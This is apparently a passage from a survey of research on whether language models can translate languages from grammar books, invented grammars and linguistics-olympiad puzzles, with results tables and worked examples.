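Explanations might make translations more natural without bringing them closer to a particular reference translation, and overlap scores would miss that benefit. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a benefit with native speakers of Kanuri, a language spoken by about 9.7 million people, mostly in and around northeast Nigeria. They scanned a 373-page grammar not previously available in digital form. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then translated English sentences using a dictionary and either the full grammar or only the 2,001 sentence pairs extracted from it.

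Without seeing the English, Kanuri speakers compared each output with a native speaker's translation and chose the more natural one. To test accuracy, other speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original meaning. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means the judges chose the output as often as the native translation.

On general vocabulary, the sentence pairs scored 15.4 for fluency and 28.9 for accuracy, while the full grammar scored 8.7 and 21.2. On sentences about health and humanitarian aid, both scored 35.3 for accuracy, and the pairs were slightly ahead in fluency. The differences are small, and the accuracy gap on general vocabulary is about four sentences out of 102. But nothing in the judgments suggests that the explanations had a benefit that chrF missed.

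Shaw and colleagues also had a linguist with no real knowledge of Kanuri translate 102 of the sentences using the grammar and dictionary. The linguist scored 11.5 for fluency and 26.9 for accuracy, about the same as GPT-4.1 when it was given the sentence pairs. In a rerun of the Kalamang test, GPT-4.1 scored 54.2 on chrF++ with parallel sentences and 55.1 when the grammar was added, which is well within the margin of error.

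### Unable to use explanations, or seldom in need of them

These results may mean that models can't turn a written explanation into a correct translation. If so, models should still mistranslate sentences that depend on an explanation, even when the prompt includes the right passage. A competent person with the same book should also translate better than the model.

The other reading is that translating ordinary sentences rarely requires an explanation. One of the book's examples is *bal se sorat koraru* 'The dog has bitten the fish'. A reader who knows only the words for 'dog', 'fish' and 'bite' will probably guess who bit whom without knowing that *=at* marks the object. When translating into the language, a model that omits *=at* leaves out only two of the sentence's 16 letters, so its score falls only a little. On this reading, explanations should start to help when the test depends on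 grammar, and people should gain little from them on ordinary sentences.

The Quechua study is the best evidence that models can't use explanations. Court and Elsner chose sentences to show particular grammatical constructions and hand-picked the passages that explained them, but the passages didn't help. Gloss prediction in Kalamang also supports this, because it is a grammatical task and models did worse with the whole book than with its examples alone. The full grammar brought no benefit in Kanuri either, even though many of the sentences were long and complex.

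The Kanuri linguist's result fits the second reading better. With the grammar, the linguist did about as well as a model with only sentence pairs, so the grammar may not have contained much to help anyone with those sentences. But nobody tested the linguist without the explanations, and the grammar included the model's examples.

The strongest evidence that models can make at least some use of grammar explanations comes from *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested translation into English from Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. One prompt listed the dictionary entries and grammar rules relevant to the sentence. The other placed the same rules in a worked analysis that combined the words into phrases step by step and left blanks for the model to fill in the meanings.

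In Chintang, the worked analysis raised the chrF score of Qwen3-14B from 26.5 to 34.1 and that of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 31.6 to 36.5. Both models gained less than 2 points in Xibe, and the smallest model tested benefited little or got worse.

The gain may have come more from the information in the analysis than from the rules, so these results do not show that the models were applying rules they had previously ignored. The analysis came from sentences that linguists had annotated by hand, and it marked which word depended on which. A list of rules doesn't contain that information. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write the analysis themselves, the models copied the format but often got the sentence structure wrong.

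Both readings are probably partly right. Models can use grammar once someone has worked out how it applies to a given sentence, but they often fail to work that out themselves. Much of this failure doesn't show up on ordinary test sentences, because word meanings and a few similar examples are usually enough for a middling score. Models also don't seem completely unable to apply rules themselves, since Petty and colleagues found that models given only formal rules for invented languages translated many sentences correctly.

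None of these studies gave a whole grammar to one of the strongest models of 2026, so models may already be better at using explanations than the studies suggest. A decisive test would use sentences that depend on a rule the prompt explains without an example, and compare a model's performance on them with and without the explanation. Such rules are hard to find in most grammar books because linguists nearly always print an example beside each one.

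## Applying written rules in languages built for the test

An experimenter who invents a language can state a rule without giving any example of it, and can make sure that no model has been trained on the language.

Invented languages can also make scoring more exact. If one set of rules produces each sentence together with its translation, the experimenter knows the correct answer and can use exact match instead of overlap scores. The experimenter can also change one property at a time, for example by making two languages that differ only in the position of the verb. Kalamang and Mandan, by contrast, differ in word length, in how often words recur and in much else, so any of these could explain why a grammar book helped with Kalamang but hardly at all with Mandan.

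A language used to test how well models learn from descriptions needs new words as well as new rules. People have written a great deal in constructed languages such as Esperanto and Klingon, so models may already know them. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 existing constructed languages. With no description, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) averaged 35.2 on chrF++ when translating into English from languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones, but 14.5 from languages with made-up words. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, by 9.8 points for the made-up vocabularies and 5.1 for the borrowed ones.

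### How a synchronous grammar produces a sentence pair

A synchronous grammar is a set of paired rules that generates a sentence in two languages at once. Each rule has one symbol on the left and two expansions on the right, one for each language. The symbols stand for kinds of phrase or word: S for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and V for a verb. Five rules are enough for one sentence in English and the toy language:

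```
1.  S   →  ⟨ NP VP ,  NP VP ⟩
2.  VP  →  ⟨ V NP ,  NP V ⟩
3.  NP  →  ⟨ the dogs ,  kelune ⟩
4.  NP  →  ⟨ the child ,  famit ⟩
5.  V   →  ⟨ bite ,  sorab ⟩
```

Rule 2 puts the verb before its object in English and after it in the toy language. A derivation starts from S and replaces one symbol at a time, on both sides, until only words remain:

```
Start     S                           S
Rule 1    NP VP                       NP VP
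Rule 3    the dogs VP                 kelune VP
Rule 2    the dogs V NP               kelune NP V
Rule 5    the dogs bite NP            kelune NP sorab
Rule 4    the dogs bite the child     kelune famit sorab
```

Every step applies the same rule to matching symbols on the two sides, so the sentences always correspond. To translate, a reader works out which rules produced the English sentence, then applies them on the other side.

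The grammars that Petty and colleagues gave to models work in the same way but have more layers. Their sample prompt asks for a translation of *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. Deriving those three words takes 15 rule applications, two of which insert elements that never appear in the sentence. The same derivation produces the translation, *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*, where *vacfaq* is the object, *tuvrol* the verb and *zatpuj* the subject. The model isn't told directly that the second language puts the object first, and has to work this out from the rules that reverse the order of their parts.

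### Grammar size and sentence length

Petty and colleagues tested GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and three small open models from Google's Gemma 3 family. Each prompt contained an explanation of how synchronous grammars work, one grammar, and one sentence of 3 to 50 words. In the main experiment, the first language had English word order and the second put the verb last. The table gives exact match as a percentage, with chrF++ beside it for the two stronger models.

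| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact match | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exact match | GPT-5-mini, chrF++ | GPT-5-nano, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 4.6 |
| 77 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 92.5 | 99.4 | 3.3 |
| 117 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 99.4 | 2.9 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 99.2 | 57.5 | 94.0 | 0.8 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 97.0 | 8.3 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| 6,037 | 68.8 | 95.2 | 2.9 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
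| 8,037 | 48.7 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 44.3 | 0.0 |

The Gemma models translated no sentences correctly in this experiment. The smallest still scored about 11 on chrF++, as did Gemini 1.5 Flash when it translated into Kalamang with no description.

For GPT-5, the gap between chrF++ and exact match grew from 3 points with 57 rules to 42 points with 8,037. With 4,037 rules, GPT-5-mini got only one sentence in twelve right but scored 65.3 on chrF++, about 10 points above GPT-4.1's best score on Kalamang. Nearly every translation could therefore be wrong at a Kalamang score of 55, but the score doesn't prove this, because natural sentences have several good translations.

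The number of rules in these grammars mostly reflects the size of their vocabulary. The 57-rule grammar in the sample prompt has 26 rules for sentence structure and 31 that pair words or silent elements. The sizes in the table fit a fixed core of 37 rules plus 20, 40, 80, 800, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 more, so the larger grammars probably differ only in having more words. This suggests that GPT-5 had difficulty finding the right entry in a very long word list, a narrower problem than the one Petty and colleagues describe, who conclude that models struggle to apply more rules over longer derivations.

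GPT-5's most common mistake was to choose the wrong word from the second language's vocabulary, as if it had written *gupo* 'fish' instead of *famit* 'child'. It also left some words untranslated and omitted others. (The paper's abstract lists invented words instead of omissions as the third main type of error, but in the detailed analysis, invented words appear mainly when the script changes.) Mistakes in word order alone were less frequent. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 produced all the right words for 55.8% of the sentences and a fully correct translation for 48.7%, so about 7% of its outputs had the right words in the wrong order.

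Longer sentences were also harder. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5 got 95.0% right when sentences averaged 5.5 words, 85.9% at 10.5 words, 75.3% at 20.5 and 73.4% at 36.5. A constant error rate of about 1% per word would lower accuracy from 95% to 71%, which is close to the actual fall, although accuracy at the middle lengths was a few points lower than this predicts. The fall therefore seems to come mostly from longer sentences having more words to get wrong, rather than from more errors in handling their structure.

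The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. In a second experiment with apparently the same settings and 8,026 rules, GPT-5 got 21.2% right, compared with 48.7% in the first.

### Word order, agreement and script

The word order of the second language made almost no difference to GPT-5. Petty and colleagues gave the first language English word order and the second language one of three orders. With 826 rules, GPT-5 got 85.8% right when both languages had the same order, 87.9% when the second language put the verb last, and 85.0% when it put the object first and the subject last. Fewer than 1% of the world's languages use object-first, subject-last order, so the model can't have relied on familiarity with it.

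The weaker models' accuracy depended on word order. With only 46 rules, GPT-5-nano translated 89.2% of sentences correctly when the order stayed the same, but 12.1% when the verb moved to the end. It still had all the right words for 80.4% of the verb-final sentences. The largest Gemma model fell from 37.1% to zero. These models could use the grammar as a word list but mostly failed to apply its word-order rules, even though each grammar stated them completely.

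Agreement, where the verb changes with its subject, was harder for every model in the GPT-5 family. In one invented language, the verb *tor* becomes *torik* after 'I', *toro* after 'he' or 'she' and *toron* after 'they'. The table gives GPT-5's exact-match scores when neither, one or both languages marked agreement.

| First language marks agreement | Second language marks agreement | 25 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
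|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 99.6 | 96.7 | 72.9 |
| Yes | No | 40.0 | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 44.6 | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| No | Yes | 40.8 | 39.2 | 24.6 |

Petty and colleagues report that translating into a language that adds agreement is the hardest case. This was true with the largest grammar, but with 25 rules, all three kinds of language pair with agreement were about equally hard.

Oddly, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both got just 40.0% right with 25 rules when translating from a language with agreement into one without it. This should be fairly easy, since the model only has to drop the ending. The two models' scores are within 3 points of each other in nearly every row and size of the agreement experiment, although GPT-5-mini was far behind on large grammars everywhere else. When a strong and a weak model fail equally often, the test itself may be limiting both, for instance because the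 scoring rejects a second correct translation of some sentences. Agreement probably makes translation harder, but perhaps not by as much as the table suggests.

With 826 rules, GPT-5 made more errors when the second language used a non-Latin script. It got 86.3% right in plain Latin letters and 90.0% with added accents, but 80.4% in Cyrillic and 81.2% in Hebrew letters. GPT-5-mini got only 40.8% right in Hebrew letters, against 76.2% in Cyrillic. Petty and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce sequences of characters that resemble their training data, even when the prompt supplies the right ones.

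The exception is Hebrew with vowel points, the small marks around the letters. No model got any sentence right, even with 46 rules, while GPT-5 scored 99.6% on Hebrew without points with the same number of rules. GPT-5 may be extremely bad at writing the points. Another possible explanation is that computers can store the same pointed letter as different sequences of characters, so exact match could mark correct answers wrong unless the experimenters had first converted the text to a single form.

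### Grammars with hundreds of structural rules

The synchronous grammars grew by adding words. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the number of structural rules grows too. Models received a grammar for a single language and a string of symbols, and had to say whether the grammar could produce the string. With the toy grammar above, the answer would be yes for *kelune famit sorab* and no for *sorab kelune famit*. This is like checking whether a translation is grammatical without checking whether it is correct.

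The researchers generated 200 random grammars, each with fewer than 500 structural rules and fewer than 500 word rules. Models had to judge whether a grammar could produce a given string of 1 to 50 symbols. Some strings came from the grammar, and the rest were random sequences that it could not produce. Guessing would get 50% right. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 70.4% right, GPT-4.1-mini 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2%, GPT-4.1-nano 54.1% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Three small open models did no better than guessing.

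Every model fell to chance or below as the number of structural rules approached 500. Accuracy also dropped quickly once strings passed a certain length, somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols. The wrong answers were random sequences, which are easy to rule out, so models would probably do even worse on strings that differ from a correct one by a single symbol.

One solved case shows why the work grows so fast. GPT-4.1-mini had to check a string of five symbols against a grammar in which a sentence consists of two parts. It listed the four places where the string could divide, looked for rules that could produce each part, and found that one rule, applied three times, produced most of the first four symbols. In a larger grammar, a sentence can divide in many more ways, and so can each of its parts. The standard method takes time in proportion to the number of rules and the cube of the string's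 length, so a string ten times as long needs about a thousand times as much work.

The models didn't do this extra work. As the strings grew, their responses lengthened to around a tenth of the allowed maximum and then became shorter. Petty, Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules, but on longer ones they increasingly guessed from features such as its length. One rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their responses also became shorter on longer strings, so they may well have begun to guess too.

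Training two of the small models on strings labelled with the correct answers did not measurably improve their performance. A yes-or-no answer gives a model little information about the procedure it should have followed.

Random grammars are also harder to read than a linguist's grammar of a human language. Their symbols have names such as NT97, and knowing the rule for one symbol doesn't help the reader predict the rule for another. In a human language, a reader who learns that objects come before verbs can make good guesses about the rest of the grammar. Results for random grammars are therefore a poor guide to how many rules a model can manage in a human language.

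### Enciphered French and Latin

The prompts in the tests with synchronous grammars and random grammars contained no examples, so those tests can't show whether explanations are more useful than examples. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) compares the two, using grammar explanations written in ordinary prose.

The researchers created new languages by enciphering French and Latin. The cipher replaced some letters with other letters and some with consonant-vowel pairs, using a new random key for each test item. Within one item, a French ending always turned into the same sequence, so the grammar stayed regular. For a third set of languages, they also reversed the order of all the letters in French sentences. This turned suffixes into prefixes and put the last word first, so they rewrote the grammar to match. They took the grammars from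 English Wikipedia pages on French and Latin and enciphered only the French or Latin words, leaving the explanations in English.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then translated short phrases and sentences. Every prompt contained the dictionary entries the model needed. Some prompts added the relevant grammar excerpt, and others added only the translated examples from it. Most of the dictionary words did not appear in the grammar, so the model usually couldn't copy the form it needed and had to apply a rule.

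The table gives the percentage of correct translations into the invented languages when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The last column is for the same model after further training.

| What the translation requires | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and grammar excerpt | Grammar excerpt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural masculine nouns with adjectives | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
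| Plural feminine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb forms | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb forms and plural nouns | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Plural nouns and participle agreement in a relative clause | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Latin verbs, nouns and adjectives (average of four sets) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the dictionary alone, the model got nothing right. The explanations clearly helped with simple plurals when translating in either direction. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model translated 97% of plural nouns into English correctly with the excerpt and 40% with the examples.

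This ability disappeared quickly as the number of steps increased. French dictionaries list adjectives in the masculine singular, so for a masculine noun, the model only had to make the adjective plural. For a feminine noun, it had to make the adjective feminine and then plural, and accuracy fell from 31% to 3%. When a sentence combined a verb form with plural nouns and adjectives, the model got almost nothing right.

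Marmonier and colleagues next trained the model on worked reasoning, texts that go step by step from the dictionary and grammar to the correct translation. They used new cipher keys and paraphrased excerpts so that the model could not memorise the answers. Average accuracy with the excerpt rose from 9.5% to 62.9%. When the prompt contained only the examples, the trained model averaged 1.4%, so it still needed the excerpt.

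The training didn't carry over to Latin, which the researchers had deliberately left out. Accuracy translating into enciphered Latin stayed near zero, even though the scoring ignored word order, and average accuracy translating from it into English fell from about 10% to about 1%. Within French, training on easy rules didn't carry over to hard ones either. After five of the seven training stages, the model still scored 0% on participle agreement in relative clauses, which came in the sixth. Training only on two of the most complex combinations worked better, raising accuracy on simple plurals from 66% to 92% and on relative clauses from 0% to 34%.

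The trained model had probably learned to work through a grammar of French, not grammars in general. The cipher changed how French forms looked but left the rules the same, and a model that has practised those rules hundreds of times needs the excerpt mainly for the new spellings of the endings. Even before this training, GPT-4o-mini may have been helped by English explanations of French plurals, which were almost certainly in its original training data. Marmonier and colleagues propose training on a wider range of languages, or with methods that reward good outputs instead of supplying worked solutions.

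The task was easier than real translation because the researchers put exactly the right dictionary entries in each prompt and no test item was longer than one sentence. They tested only one model, which is fairly weak by 2026 standards.

### Camlang and its human learner

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, tested models with a complete grammar book for Camlang, a language they constructed. Camlang's features all occur in human languages but, as far as they know, not in this combination. The grammar covers sounds, word forms and sentence structure, and a dictionary lists the word stems used in the test. Unlike the synchronous grammars, the book explains its rules in English and includes sample sentences.

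The researchers then translated questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, into Camlang by hand. Models answer most of these questions correctly in English, so a wrong answer in Camlang most likely means that the model misread the question. GPT-5 scored 98% in English and 47% in Camlang. The other models scored lower in Camlang, with the lowest at 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five possible answers. One person who used the same grammar and dictionary scored 87%.

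The scores may overstate how well the models used the grammar. A reader who looks up 'bird', 'wing' and 'fly' can often pick the right answer without knowing how the words fit together. People who checked the models' reasoning found that most correct answers came from matching words this way. GPT-5 was a partial exception. It applied some of the rules, and its reasoning was more often incomplete than wrong.

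The human score is the best sign that the book contains enough information to answer the questions. But it comes from a single participant, who could have learned from one question to the next, as the Kalamang learner could. Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary. Still, a little practice would not easily explain a 40-point gap.

### Do models follow rules only when they are few, formal and complete?

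Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence against Aycock and colleagues, who found that grammatical explanations added nothing significant beyond the words they contain. The two findings are compatible. GPT-5's results show that a model can translate from rules alone. Aycock and colleagues tested whether explanations still help a model that also has examples, and the tests with synchronous grammars can't settle that question.

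The French experiments do test that question, and for simple rules the result was the opposite. Several differences from the Kalamang test could explain this. In the French experiments, the sentences required the rule, the researchers had already picked the right excerpt, and scoring by exact match, unlike chrF++, gave no credit for a word with the wrong ending.

The Southern Quechua study is harder to reconcile with the French results, because Court and Elsner also picked the passages by hand and chose sentences that illustrated particular constructions. But their test used whole sentences, many of which probably involved several suffixes. GPT-4o-mini also failed at about that level of difficulty in French.

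So the claim that models don't use explanations is too strong. The alternative, that models follow rules only when the rules are few, formal and complete, is partly right, and the evidence is best for "few". More words, more structural rules and more steps per sentence all lowered accuracy, although stronger models could handle more of each. With a small vocabulary, GPT-5 translated nearly every sentence correctly, including long ones with clauses inside clauses.

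GPT-4o-mini followed plain English explanations of French plurals, so rules don't have to be formal. Formal notation may still make rules easier to apply, but none of these studies gave a model the same grammar in both forms. A complete grammar is not enough, since models still made mistakes with Camlang's grammar, which was complete by design, and with the random grammars, which were complete by definition. Completeness may not be necessary either, but testing this would require deleting rules from a grammar and measuring which translations fail.

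GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the strongest model in any of these tests of written rules, so newer models may handle larger grammars. The synchronous grammars are also an easy case because they pair each word with a specific counterpart, and Petty and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how well models can apply explicit rules. GPT-5 got between half and three quarters of the sentences right with a synchronous grammar of about 4,000 words and no irregularities. For comparison, the Kalamang dictionary has more than 3,000 definitions.

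## Working out a language from examples, and the help of prior knowledge

Linguistics olympiads are contests in which secondary-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples, without a grammar book.

### Solving a small puzzle

Here is a short puzzle in a newly invented language:

```
1.  lopa nabekti      'I saw the stone.'
2.  lopa wibekti      'She saw the stone.'
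3.  hirem wibekmi     'She will see the bread.'
4.  hirem nadurtu     'I carried the bread.'
```

The solver has to translate 'She will carry the stone.'

The first step is to align the words. *Lopa* appears in both sentences about a stone and *hirem* in both sentences about bread, so these are the nouns, and the other word must contain the verb and its subject. Sentences 1 and 2 differ only in *na-* and *wi-*, which must mean 'I' and 'she'. The tense changes from past to future between sentences 2 and 3, and *-ti* changes to *-mi*, so these endings must mark tense, and the remaining *bek* must mean 'see'.

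Removing *na-* from the verb in sentence 4 leaves *durtu*. If *dur* means 'carry', the past ending here is *-tu*, not *-ti*. The ending's vowel most likely depends on the verb's vowel, with *i* after *e* and *u* after *u*. The future ending after *dur* should then be *-mu*, and the answer is *lopa widurmu*. The form *widurmu* does not appear in the puzzle, and a solver who overlooked the vowels would wrongly write *widurmi*.

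Real puzzles are longer and less tidy. An evaluation library from UK Government BEIS includes one on Beja, a language of north-east Africa, in which *kiidbil* means 'he is not collecting' and *kitdibil* means 'she is not collecting'. The letter that changes with the subject is in the middle of the verb, and the rest of the verb changes too. In *Think Fast* (2026), four medallists of the international contest estimated that puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad take from 8 minutes to solve at the easiest level to 75 minutes at the hardest.

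### Respelled puzzles

A model that already knows a language can answer a puzzle about it without working anything out from the examples. Bean et al., in *LINGOLY* (2024), tested 11 models on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. On the harder puzzles, the best model answered 38.7% of questions correctly, 24.7 points more than it did without the examples. It could therefore answer about 14% by guessing or from memory.

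In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage. In 82 of the UK puzzles, they deleted the languages' names and any mention of where people speak them, and consistently replaced the letters of the foreign words with other letters. They made up to six respelled versions of each puzzle.

Replacing letters at random could ruin a puzzle. The Turkish suffix meaning 'without' is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. Speakers pronounce the two vowels in each pair with similar lip and tongue positions, so it is natural to group them. A respelling can exchange one pair for another but must not split a pair. Khouja and colleagues wrote rules like this by hand for every puzzle. In the small puzzle above, swapping *e* with *o* and *i* with *u* turns sentence 1 into *lepa naboktu* and the answer into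 *lepa wudirmi*, and the same steps still lead to the answer.

Measured by exact match, the best models got about 59% of the original questions right and at most 48% of the respelled ones. GPT-5 had the 48% score, with 81% right at the easiest of the five levels and 31% at the hardest. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst version of each question, GPT-5 scored 29%, so it often solved one spelling of a puzzle and failed another.

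Scores fell much further for well-known languages, dropping by 57 to 59 percentage points on puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. When the prompt lacked the information needed to solve the questions, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original ones right, but only 2% of the respelled ones. One of its correct answers was a Welsh translation of 'A doctor went to Wales', which it could produce because it knew Welsh. Memorised answers can't fully explain the drop, since scores fell by a similar amount on five puzzles that were not yet online.

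Some of the drop may come from the odd spelling itself rather than from lost knowledge, because respelling also makes puzzles harder for people. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 volunteers either the original or a respelled version of one of six fairly easy puzzles, and performance was 5.7% lower on the respelled versions. Models trained to reason at length did 5.8% worse on the same puzzles when they were respelled. The unfamiliar spelling could therefore explain the models' whole drop on those six puzzles, but it can't explain the drop in Italian.

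Khouja and colleagues also wrote out the solving steps for two puzzles and added them to the prompts of four models. The models' average score on the respelled versions rose from 66% to 76%. This fits the result with enciphered French, where explanations helped when a question depended on a rule. But the researchers tried this on only two puzzles, which they chose for their short solutions.

### Puzzles with a missing example

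Another way to test whether a model relies on the examples is to delete one it needs. Without sentence 4 in the small puzzle, no solver could know the word for 'carry', and the right response would be that the word can't be determined.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used a program to search 53 UK olympiad puzzles for examples containing a word that a question requires and that appears in no other example. The program found at least one such example in 46 of the puzzles, and in each it deleted the one that affected the most questions. Three frontier models then tried to solve the damaged puzzles, with instructions to abstain if the information was insufficient. They rarely abstained, and they often still gave the correct answer.

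The correct answers could come from memory, because the puzzles date from 2010 to 2025 and are public. They could also come from sound reasoning, because the program compares whole words and so treats a verb form as lost even when its stem and endings survive in other sentences. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this limitation. The program can also make the opposite mistake. It would treat sentence 4 as safe to delete, because neither *nadurtu* nor 'carried' appears in the question or its answer. The low rate of abstention is still a concern for anyone who gives a model an incomplete description, since the model will probably fill the gaps without mentioning them.

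### The 2026 olympiad and its jury

Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad while the problems were still confidential. The problems cover sounds and spelling in Central Alaskan Yup'ik, colour words in Yélî Dnye, sentence structure in Iquito, family terms in Sakurabiat and verb forms in Komnzo.

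The organisers first ran an open competition, which drew 731 submissions from 46 teams. Each submission had 30 minutes and no internet access, and ran on one NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor that fits hardly any model above 14 billion parameters. The winner scored 19.8 out of 100, while the organisers' own attempt with the same model scored 9.4. The difference came from better settings and answer handling. For example, the top teams relaxed a default setting that discourages a model from repeating characters, because words in these languages often contain repeated sequences. Training on past puzzles did not help. Asking the model to reason before answering lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, partly because the reasoning used up the 30 minutes.

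Each of these automatic scores is the geometric mean of chrF and exact match (the square root of their product). The winner's chrF of 31.6 and exact match of 12.4% give a score of 19.8.

Sánchez and colleagues also ran 15 existing models without the competition's limits. Members of the olympiad's jury then marked solutions from five systems by the same criteria as the students' papers, without knowing which system had written each solution. They gave points for the answers and for each rule the solver correctly explained.

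| System | Automatic score | Jury score | Standing among the 255 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 | Gold medal, fourth place |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 | Silver medal |
| Four mid-size open models, best answer to each task | 33.5 | 20.3 | Below honourable mention |
| Competition winner | 19.8 | 5.9 | Bottom 5% |
| Competition entry ranked 11th | 14.6 | 2.5 | Bottom 5% |

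GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.2 in automatic marking, but the jury did not mark its answers. The score for the four open models is an upper limit, because the organisers used the correct answers to pick the best response each time.

Automatic scores were about 13 points too high for the three weak systems and about 4 points too low for the two strong ones. Automatic scoring does not count explanations, which were often poor or meaningless in the weak systems and earned the strong ones extra points. It also gives partial credit for wrong answers that copy material from the puzzle, which is why Khouja and colleagues avoided the chrF metric. In one of their puzzles, the Ulwa for 'your iguana', addressed to several people, is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which has the wrong possessive in the wrong place but shares most of its letters with the correct word because the puzzle supplied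 *kahma* 'iguana'.

The jury's ranking of the five systems matched their ranking by automatic score. This is weak support for automatic scoring, because the organisers had picked systems from across the whole range. The two methods could easily rank models of similar strength differently.

The explanations are in effect short grammars written by the models, and the jury found faults even in the best ones. The models sometimes gave inconsistent explanations of the same feature within one problem. Gemini first wrote that Yélî Dnye forms words for objects by doubling colour words. In answer to a later question directly about the origin of the colour words, it correctly wrote that doubling forms some of them. The prompts may have encouraged such inconsistency, since they called for a separate explanation for each task. But they don't explain why every model missed the *-a-* that marks part of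 the past tense in Komnzo, though some students found it.

Writing the unfamiliar language was often harder than understanding it. None of the top ten competition entries got a single translation into Komnzo exactly right, although translating from Komnzo into English was their best task. Similarly, someone who hasn't noticed the vowel rule in the small puzzle can still understand *widurmu* but cannot write it.

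### Knowledge of the olympiad languages

Sánchez and colleagues found few signs that Claude Opus 4.8 did well because it already knew something about the languages. They gave nine large models multiple-choice questions that required recognising real words of each language. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% right and Opus only 52.5%, though Opus solved far more of the olympiad problems. Across the nine models, the correlation between knowledge of the languages and the automatic score was 0.38, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

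They also removed the languages' names and all background information from the problems. Averaged over three runs, none of the seven models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. Yélî Dnye was the only language with a clear effect, a drop of 5.8 points, because its name contained a clue. *Dnye* means 'language', and one task involved the phrase *nkéli dnye* 'English language'.

This doesn't contradict the results from respelled puzzles. The UK puzzles include Italian and Japanese, which models know well, while the international contest used languages with very little text online. Sánchez and colleagues also kept the original spelling, so a model that recognised some words could still use them. Respelling the 2026 problems would be a stricter test.

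### Borrowed and invented vocabularies

Partial knowledge can come from related languages as well. Of the 21 constructed languages that Jeong and colleagues tested, Interlingua has a borrowed vocabulary and Kotava an invented one. These two sentences both mean 'All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights':

```
Interlingua:  Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal
              in dignitate e in derectos.
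Kotava:       Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf is miltaf gu
              bagaliuca is rokeem.
```

Most English speakers can guess what the Interlingua sentence means, but the Kotava sentence contains no clues for them. Open-weight models also scored higher on average with borrowed vocabularies (35.2) than with invented ones (14.5).

Part of that gap is an artefact, because a model gains points by copying *human* and *equal* into its translation. Jeong and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score that copying the whole sentence would earn. After this correction, the open-weight models still scored higher on borrowed vocabularies, by 20.1 to 4.5. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the gap shrank to 33.8 against 31.1. These two models have probably learned a good deal of Klingon and Quenya from the web. Both translated 'A woman is reading' into Klingon perfectly, while none of the ten open-weight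 models produced a meaningful sentence. Resemblance to a known language seems to matter mainly when the model hasn't already learned the words.

Borrowed words also have to stay recognisable to help a model. The inventor of Volapük altered its European vocabulary so heavily that models scored much lower on it than on similar languages. When translating into English, Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.3 on Interlingua but only 19.0 on Lojban, whose vocabulary also counts as borrowed. Its Lojban score was about the same as its 19.6 on Quenya, whose vocabulary is invented.

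Dictionary entries in the prompt can partly replace this missing knowledge, which is why they helped Qwen3.5-9B more with invented vocabularies (9.8 points) than with borrowed ones (5.1). For OLMo-2-13B, another open model, the gains were 8.2 and 6.2 points. A better lookup might have helped more, because the researchers supplied the entry spelled most like each word, which may be the wrong one when a word has several endings.

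Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers describe most things with combinations. A hovercraft is *tomo tawa telo*, literally 'water-moving house', and an eel is *kala linja* 'rope fish'. Most of the 21 languages were easier to translate into English than from English, but the two strongest models did better translating into Toki Pona, averaging 52.1, than from it into English, averaging 34.5. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since 'water-moving house' could be almost any vessel with a cabin. Scoring probably adds to the difference. 'Houseboat' might be a reasonable translation, but it gets little credit if the reference translation uses 'hovercraft', whereas any two Toki Pona sentences are likely to share some of the 130 words.

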